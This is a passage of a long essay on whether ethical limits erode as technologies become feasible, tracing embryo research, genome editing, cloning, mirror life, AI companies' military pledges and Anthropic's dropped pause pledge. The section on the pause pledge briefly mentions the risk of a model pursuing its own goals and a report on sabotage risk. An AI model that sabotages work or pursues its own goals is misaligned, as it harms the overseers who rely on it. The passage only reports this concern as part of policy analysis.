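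No scientist could have broken the rule at the time. Walters and Kass both told the Ethics Advisory Board that nobody had yet reported growing a human embryo past the blastocyst, a hollow ball of about a hundred cells that forms at around five days. Kass predicted that researchers would go further. He wrote that every argument for studying embryos up to that stage also supported continuing, because researchers could not answer all their questions about how tissues and organs develop by studying blastocysts.

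In May 2016 two teams, one in Cambridge and one in New York, reported growing human embryos for 12 or 13 days. They stopped then because of the 14-day rule. But in a commentary published in Nature alongside the news, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues asked for the rule to be reconsidered. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many institutions follow, took longer experiments off its list of forbidden research. It asked countries to hold public discussions first, and said that special review committees might approve such work where the public supported it and the law allowed it. In late 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days, which only Parliament could grant.

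None of the original reasons for the limit had changed. The primitive streak still appears at about the same time, and any moral significance it had in 1984 remains. But researchers could now hope to learn why so many pregnancies fail in their third and fourth weeks. The benefit and the chance of success had both increased, so a scientist could favour a later limit without caring any less about embryos.

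Hyun and his colleagues also argued that the rule was a compromise between people who valued the research and people who wanted to protect embryos, and had never been a claim about when an embryo acquires moral status. It is reasonable to renegotiate a compromise when circumstances change, but this one had given the protectors of embryos almost nothing for more than thirty years, because no scientist could have kept an embryo alive long enough to reach the limit. If researchers ask for new terms as soon as the rule restricts them, the other side never gets the protection it agreed to.

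This matters most for the committee's aim of reassuring the public, since people can't rely on a limit that moves when scientists reach it. Judged by that aim, the new guidelines look like erosion, though fairly mild, because the society insisted on public support and could not change the law.

### Heritable genome editing

Doctors can edit genes in a patient's blood or liver without the patient's children inheriting the changes. This is called somatic editing. In germline editing, they edit an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the changes on. The sociologist John Evans wrote in 2021 that for most of the previous fifty years nearly everyone in the debate had treated this difference as a moral barrier. He placed it on a slippery slope with a society of routine genetic enhancement at the bottom. He thought the barrier had become too weak to stop anyone, and that most of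 the possible barriers further down were not strong enough to replace it.

The barrier came under pressure after 2012, when the editing tool CRISPR made precise changes to DNA much easier. In December 2015 scientists from several countries met in Washington to discuss it. STAT and Harvard (2016), in a report on American opinion, summarised the organisers' conclusion that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing". In their full statement, the organisers said that nobody should proceed until scientists had dealt with the questions of safety and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. They also said that the question should be revisited regularly.

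Fourteen months later a committee of the US national academies reported that trials might become permissible, but only after much more research, and only for serious diseases with no reasonable alternative and under strict supervision. The committee called for continuing public consultation but did not require broad agreement beforehand.

The committee therefore kept the safety condition but dropped the condition about society, which had not been met. The poll by STAT and Harvard had found that most Americans opposed changing the genes of unborn babies, even to reduce the risk of serious disease. The committee's main argument was that some couples could not otherwise have a healthy child who was genetically their own, which is a good argument but was just as good in 2015. Little had changed since then except that the technique had kept improving, so this is the best candidate for erosion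 in the history of biotechnology. The main doubt is that the two committees shared only some members, so the change may owe as much to the difference in membership as to anyone's change of mind.

Public opinion doesn't seem to have followed the experts. In March of Dimes/Harris Research's *America* (1992), a poll of about 1,000 people, 84 percent approved of changing human cells to stop children inheriting a usually fatal disease. Only 43 percent approved of doing so to improve children's physical characteristics, and 42 percent to improve their intelligence. By 2016, when the technique was close to practical, most people opposed editing even to prevent disease. The later poll asked about "unborn babies", which may have put people off, so the two results do not prove that opposition grew, but they give no sign that it faded as the technology improved. The 1992 answers also suggest that many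 people never put the moral barrier where Evans's experts did, and cared more about whether the aim was to prevent illness or to enhance.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The organisers of a second international summit, held in Hong Kong the week of his announcement, called his work irresponsible but also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials.

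Others responded to the proof that someone could make an edited baby by asking for a stricter limit. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had helped to develop CRISPR, and Paul Berg, who had organised the letter of 1974.

The dispute became commercial in 2025. American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to study editing embryos to prevent inherited disease, and Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. In May of that year, three organisations representing the makers and developers of cell and gene therapies called for a ten-year international moratorium. They had a business reason as well as a moral one, because their members sell or study somatic treatments and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against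 gene editing. A fixed-length moratorium is weaker than the 2015 conditions in that it expires on a set date, whether or not anyone has answered the objections.

### Cloning a human being

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many European countries signed a treaty against human cloning the following year, and in 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman. The US House of Representatives also passed a ban that year, but the Senate did not.

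Kass testified for the American ban, telling Congress in *The Ethics of Cloning* (2001) that he had first written about the moral dangers of human cloning in 1967. His opposition to cloning was intact more than thirty years later, although his opposition to IVF had weakened within eight years. This counts against the idea that people get used to any reproductive technology they keep hearing about. However, he had seen a healthy IVF baby and her happy parents, but no cloned child.

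There is still no credible report of a cloned human. Opponents said that cloning would be dangerous for the child and would let parents choose a copy of an existing person, and both objections still apply. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that had produced Dolly the sheep. In their more successful experiment, they placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers, and two healthy monkeys resulted. This suggests someone could probably clone a human, but only by accepting many failed pregnancies.

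The objection to cloning people has therefore survived partial feasibility, but few people have had a strong reason to clone a baby. Almost anyone who wants a child and can't conceive has a better option, such as IVF with donated eggs or sperm. The scientists most interested in the technique wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells, not babies. From 2006 they learned to make similar cells from ordinary adult tissue, and much of the demand for cloned embryos disappeared. Researchers still obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, so the limit that held was on producing a baby, not on all human cloning.

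### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. For years some biologists regarded making one as a fascinating long-term goal, partly because it would show how far life depends on the chemistry it happens to have.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and could do irreversible harm if they spread. They recommended that nobody create such bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not real. One of them, the University of Minnesota biologist Kate Adamala, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

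The researchers had been drawn to the project as an elegant scientific problem, but they changed their minds and chose restraint after learning from immunologists and ecologists of a danger they had not considered. However, they thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so promising not to build them required most of the 38 to give up as little as the early promises in the model did. Adamala's decision is stronger evidence because she was abandoning a line of her own research, though even she did not have to turn down a method that worked.

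The warning gained support during 2025. In February, scientists and others met at Asilomar to mark fifty years since the original conference, and many backed a call not to create mirror life. Further meetings followed in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, where participants went on to discuss which steps toward mirror life researchers should also avoid.

Whether to restrict research that could lead to mirror organisms is a harder question, because parts of it are useful. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, so they could be used in long-lasting drugs, and chemists would value a tool that produced them cheaply. The same tool might also be a step toward a mirror organism. Some chemists have objected that wide restrictions would sacrifice real medical benefits to prevent a remote danger. The limit will therefore require people to give up useful work long before anyone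 can make a mirror bacterium, and chemists who gladly renounced making the organism in 2024 may be much less willing to give up the tool.

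## AI companies' pledges on weapons and surveillance

Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk each ruled out some military use of AI and later moved towards it. Anthropic has so far kept two limits that the Pentagon told it to drop. Such pledges are easier to reverse than most limits in biotechnology, because companies can usually sell the military a model they have already built.

### Google and Project Maven

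In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It held the contract through another company, and most employees heard about the work only the following spring. Thousands of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (IT-Online, 2018). They also wrote that the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder to recruit, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*.

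Some employees resigned, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Executives had told staff that it was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) obtained emails in which Google's business development staff expected the work to eventually bring in $250 million a year. Google was therefore giving up substantial potential revenue, though its parent company, Alphabet, had taken in more than $100 billion the year before.

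Pichai then published AI principles under which Google would not design or deploy weapons, or any other technology mainly meant or used to injure people or directly help someone do so. Google also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". This was much less than the employees had asked for, since Pichai said Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. He also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". He gave no specific reason for refusing weapons, so the clearest stated reasons are the employees'.

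The employees objected to work Google was already doing, so their objection did not depend on the work being infeasible. Later in 2018, Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications. Its principles may therefore have cost it less revenue than the contract's value suggests.

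### Google drops the clause

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its prohibitions on using AI for weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, introduced the new principles in Google's post *Responsible AI* without mentioning what the company had removed. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to that post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

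Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons for new principles. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that was becoming as common as mobile phones. The second was a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed that "democracies should lead" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national security. Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

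The first reason is close to a claim that AI now works, and the spread of AI doesn't make weapons less harmful. This reason may justify a new rule for general-purpose tools, but the old clause hardly restricted those because it covered only technologies whose main purpose or use was to injure people.

The argument about democracies is more serious. If authoritarian states equip their armies with AI, a democracy that goes without may be unable to defend itself or its allies. This is a reason for a company to help democratic armed forces, but not necessarily with everything. Turner (2026) argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that even someone who thinks the United States must have autonomous weapons could supply AI for some military uses and refuse others. The argument is an even weaker reason to drop the surveillance clause, because respect for people's rights is supposed to be what makes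 democracies worth defending.

The change looks like erosion, because nobody had answered the employees' arguments and AI had become much more capable. But competition for government business explains the timing at least as well as feasibility does. Donald Trump had taken office two weeks earlier, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to American defence work during 2024. Replacement explains little, because Pichai ran Google and Hassabis ran DeepMind in both 2018 and 2025.

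Hassabis's record is the closest example here of what Oppenheimer described. According to Turner, DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014 on the promise that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. In 2018 Hassabis signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reports that Hassabis later told staff that Google's principles hadn't changed, and defended military work by saying Google needed to work with governments. Turner is a critic who left over the issue, but both versions of the principles are public, and they plainly differ. If Hassabis changed his mind for good reasons, it is odd that he said the principles hadn't changed.

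### Musk and the drone contest

In July 2015 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They feared an arms race that would make such weapons cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. Musk also signed a 2018 pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

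The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons described them as feasible within years, not decades, so its signatories were objecting to a capability they considered close. However, Elon Musk gave up no business by signing, because his companies did not make such weapons.

In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that two of Elon Musk's companies, SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software for commanding drone swarms by voice. Whether this breaks Musk's pledge on lethal autonomous weapons depends on who chooses the targets. Software that turns a spoken order into a flight plan is not itself such a weapon, but Musk had also promised not to support the development of one, and swarm control is an obvious part of that development.

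The prize is small for a company of SpaceX's size, and SpaceX was already a large defence contractor, so revenue from this contest probably wasn't the main attraction. By 2026 the war in Ukraine had started much of the arms race that the letter was meant to prevent. Someone who only wanted to avoid starting a race may therefore have no remaining objection, but the war has made the fear that cheap weapons would spread more realistic. Musk's signature alone doesn't show whether his objection eroded or he never expected the pledge to bind his own companies.

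Google reportedly withdrew from the same contest after an internal ethics review. Turner credits the company for this, seeing it as a sign that its reviews can stop some projects. The withdrawal also fits the 2025 post, in which Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or used general-purpose technology. A reviewer can see what a drone-swarm contract is for, but has much less information when the customer wants a general model for purposes it won't disclose.

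### OpenAI's military ban

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the prohibited uses with a high risk of physical harm. On 10 January it rewrote the policies without those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency, suited its mission.

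This answer was fair for cybersecurity, because protecting software from hackers carries little risk of physical harm, but the new wording allowed much more than cybersecurity work. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

The timing is consistent with an effect of feasibility. OpenAI released GPT-4, a far more useful model than its predecessors, ten months before it dropped the ban, and a ban on military use is easy to keep when the military has no use for the product. OpenAI's board had also changed. Most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 left after he returned within days, but no public evidence links their departure to the new policy. The most likely explanation may be that OpenAI had never objected very strongly to military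 work as such. The old ban was one item in a long list, and OpenAI is not known to have turned away a military customer because of it.

In February 2026, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic for insisting on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*). Altman had said he supported those limits. OpenAI said its contract protected them too, but some analysts found large loopholes in it. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

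The speed of the deal suggests that rivalry and government demand drove it more than any technical advance, since OpenAI's models did not improve that day.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic did not oppose all military work. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that the military used its model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He believes that democracies need AI to defend themselves. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

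In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it. Amodei refused on the 26th, and in his statement he gave quite different reasons for the two limits.

| | Mass surveillance of Americans | Fully autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | It endangers fundamental liberties | Today's AI is too unreliable, and proper oversight and guardrails do not exist |
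| Effect of better AI on that reason | Strengthens it | Weakens the part about reliability |
| What would meet the objection | Nothing technical | Reliable models, together with oversight and guardrails |

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making AI reliable enough for them. If the models improve and the safeguards exist, Anthropic's objection would lapse, and it could supply AI for such weapons without abandoning anything it said in 2026. To outsiders, this would look the same as what Oppenheimer described, because the company would have dropped its refusal once the technology worked.

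The statement doesn't specify what level of reliability would be enough, or who would decide. Anthropic has already had trouble applying thresholds in its own safety framework, and a customer as insistent as the Pentagon would have strong reason to argue that a loose condition had been met. Oversight is a better indicator than reliability, because making a model more accurate does not create oversight. If Anthropic agreed to fully autonomous weapons after good test results but without new oversight, that would be evidence that its objection had weakened.

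The objection to surveillance, by contrast, gets stronger as the technology improves, like the objection to the neutron bomb. Amodei pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Powerful AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of every person's life. The objection is also narrow, since Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work and the objection doesn't protect people outside the United States. If Congress banned the practice, the company's limit would become largely redundant, because "any lawful use" would no longer include such surveillance.

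Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. If so, it is not obvious why the two sides fought so hard over the limits. Fortune (2026) suggested that they might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon's compromise wording would have let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

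The other issue was who should decide how AI is used. The Pentagon's position resembles Norris Bradbury's argument about the hydrogen bomb, that experts should provide the means and an elected government should choose how to use them. It is reasonable to worry that a private company might veto military operations. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions, but he thought that limiting AI to "lawful" uses was not enough because the law had not caught up with what AI can do.

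Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence in these cases that a lab sincerely objected. The company knew that refusing would be expensive, and it says the government's response has cost it billions of dollars in business. The refusal may have brought benefits too, since some people boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal, and many of Anthropic's researchers might have left if it had given in. But in February Amodei could not have been confident that those benefits would outweigh the losses. At least for surveillance, the objection survived even though the capability was feasible, a powerful customer demanded it, and a rival was ready to take the contract.

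### The designation and the courts

In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* quotes her as saying that the Pentagon's continued attempts to work with Anthropic were not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's ban on federal agencies using Anthropic's products and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company.

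On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it fails when the government needs it. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". They found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

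On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed similar decisions before. While the request is pending, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". This makes later agreements harder to interpret, because a lab that accepted the Pentagon's terms after March 2026 may have stopped objecting, or may have objected as much as before but agreed for fear of being designated a threat.

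### Google signs

Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work became public on 27 April 2026. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes their argument that rejecting all classified work was "the only way to guarantee" that Google did not become associated with serious harm. Google told staff in a memo that it worked with the military "proudly".

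The contract allows any lawful government purpose. It includes a statement that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this statement does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government uses. He thought OpenAI's contract gave somewhat more protection against surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of the text.

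Feasibility poorly explains why Google gave up its firm limit on autonomous weapons. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, so Google dropped the limit before its main product could operate such a weapon. Language models can already sort through personal records for surveillance, but Google had had that ability for some time. The most recent changes were that the Pentagon demanded these terms from every supplier, OpenAI and xAI accepted them, and Anthropic's case showed the consequences of refusing. On 1 May the Pentagon listed eight companies, including Google, with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

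The staff believe they were overruled, and many still object. Turner left DeepMind over the deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in October the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned too, over current military contracts rather than speculative fears about AI. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left the same month. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work") (王, 2026) relays his complaint to the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

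Two much more senior people left their posts in August. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman and that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and had publicly backed Anthropic in court. Turner thinks Dean honoured the pledge by leaving, but acknowledges that no public evidence shows he left because of the deal. Both changes came after Google had signed the deal, so they can't explain its decision. But if objectors keep leaving and others replace them, opposition inside DeepMind may gradually shrink.

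### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The 2018 protest was much larger than the 2026 one relative to the company's size. About 4,000 people signed the Maven letter when Alphabet had some 85,000 employees, or nearly 5 percent. The 2026 letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures in a company of roughly 190,000, or about 0.5 percent.

The smaller petition doesn't show that Google's staff had come to accept military work, because a less informed and more frightened workforce would be expected to produce fewer signatures whatever it believed. Many employees never heard about the deal because Google did not announce it internally, a researcher told the reporter Nolan. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told the same reporter that Google had afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise.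 Employees also had more to fear. Google had fired staff in 2024 for protesting against a cloud contract with Israel (Fortune, 2024), and layoffs across the industry had made engineers easier to replace.

The employees were also asking for something more expensive than in 2018, when Google could end its part in one project and lose a small fraction of its revenue. Refusing in 2026 might have led the government to treat Google as it had treated Anthropic, and Google sells cloud computing to many federal agencies and to companies that work for them. The government was also suing Google over alleged monopolies, which Turner listed in a memo to colleagues as one of the pressures on the company to give in.

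Competition from rivals explains less than it first appears to. Other companies were willing to do the Maven work in 2018, and Google gave it up anyway. The penalty for refusing was new in 2026. But Google had deleted its pledge more than a year before Hegseth threatened anyone, so the threat can explain the contract but not the change in principles that made it easier to sign.

Turner reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it could not easily replace. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to intervene, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who did not evaluate it before Google signed the contract. Managers had assured Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would never accept terms like those in the contract.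 These assurances may have persuaded some colleagues that they did not need to protest.

The 2018 employee protest did have one lasting effect. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven and might do so again. Their worry had grown when Google researchers, including Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The protest may have delayed the new contract, but it also gave the Pentagon a reason to want terms that gave Google's employees no veto.

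## AI companies' pledges to pause or withhold models

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework without its pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fall behind capabilities. Anthropic had made the best-known pledge of this kind in 2023. On the same day, the Defense Secretary gave the company three days to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused that week, at great expense, so a general willingness to drop inconvenient commitments can't explain why it gave up the pledge.

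### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, organised the if-then commitments described earlier into AI Safety Levels. These were modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic wrote that the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

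To make its pledge workable, the company said it would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had quadrupled. It designed the tests to warn it before a model became dangerous. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic had already said in a footnote that it would not count other companies' models when judging how much risk its own added, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It wrote that another company's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

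The exception grew in October 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, explain that the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. The pledge now depended on rivals, but a reader could easily have missed this, because the opening summary of the May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

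### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, but it moved the more demanding safeguards to the recommendations, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

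An appendix on competitors describes when Anthropic will still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The table compares these conditions with the original promise for a model whose safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | Pause | Delay for as long as the lead is significant |
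| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | No commitment to delay |

The last row is the situation in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The other two rows apply only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors can contain the risk. Labs keep their newest models secret, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

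In April, Anthropic added a statement to version 3.1 that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. It called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The new wording does not commit Anthropic to pausing in those cases. In its summaries of versions 3.2 and 3.3, from April and May, Anthropic describes changes to external review and to the threshold for new biological weapons, but does not mention restoring the pledge.

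### Whether the new reasons answer the old one

Anthropic's main reason was the argument, discussed earlier, that the world may end up less safe if careful developers stop while careless ones continue. This does address the original objection, because the pledge was meant to prevent a catastrophe. But Anthropic had considered and rejected a version of the argument in 2023. The company also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so no careless rival had forced it to act.

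Anthropic's estimate of what it could do alone had changed. The company introduced its third level of protection in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, but the next levels looked far harder. It cited a RAND report which concluded that nobody could currently secure a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

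Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other labs and governments to act together. Instead, government policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". Anthropic did not know this in 2023, so the change is partly a revision in response to new information.

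Williams and Freund mention another reason, which is that a company has an incentive not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if admitting it would trigger a pause. A similar problem had come up two weeks before the rewrite, on 10 February, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

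Anthropic's policy change looks a lot like what happened to the 14-day limit on embryo research, which scientists asked to extend as soon as they could reach it. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires regular reports on the risks of all its public models and some internal ones. The public may therefore know more about a risk but have less assurance that the company will stop because of it.

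The pledge is a poor example of what Oppenheimer described, because Anthropic did not argue that being able to build a dangerous model made such a model more acceptable. But growing capability did affect the timing. Anthropic gave up little by keeping the promise while the hardest thresholds were several model generations away, and it dropped the promise as its models approached them.

The commitments Anthropic kept also fit Thomas Hughes's theory of momentum. Refusing the Pentagon lost it a customer, and filtering out questions about biological weapons adds some cost to each query, but neither prevents the company from training its next model. A pause would, and it would leave expensive computers idle. However, fear of rivals alone would produce the same pattern, because a pause would help them more than any other commitment.

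Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last. Their reasoning is persuasive if the company was never going to pause, which they already thought likely, but less so as a defence of the original promise, because other people had relied on it. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the reports.

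### Whether staff had called the pledge binding

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. His best evidence is an old online exchange in which someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause commitment and called the complaint lazy.

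Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka also set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and the market probability was about zero when Mowshowitz wrote in April 2026.

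Hubinger defends himself by saying that he had described where the lines were but had not said Anthropic would never move them. Habryka acknowledges that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had been more guarded in public than his colleagues about how much the policy committed anyone to.

Private conversations are hard to verify, but Anthropic's own documents mostly support the critics. Its 2023 announcement said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of a policy the company was "unilaterally adopting". A reader would reasonably have taken this as a promise to stop even if nobody else did. Anthropic encouraged people to rely on that promise, though it may not have technically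 broken it, because it had reserved the right to change the policy.

Hardly any of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it. He objected that Anthropic should never have published it, and that its staff had gained trust and goodwill from a promise the company could not keep. Mowshowitz compared the episode to an earlier one, in which many people understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did, they heard that it had never promised not to.

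### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made the pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

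The institute, a non-profit organisation, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. It also sent each company a survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and not every expert graded every area. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

The Future of Life Institute and its reviewers are not neutral about AI risk. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are prominent for their concerns about advanced AI. Their views matter more for the grades, which are judgments, than for the finding about pledges, because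 anyone can check that finding against the published policies.

The finding holds for Anthropic. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge the change. The finding's phrase "weakened or voided" covers everything from a new exception to a deleted promise, so the four companies should not count as equal reversals.

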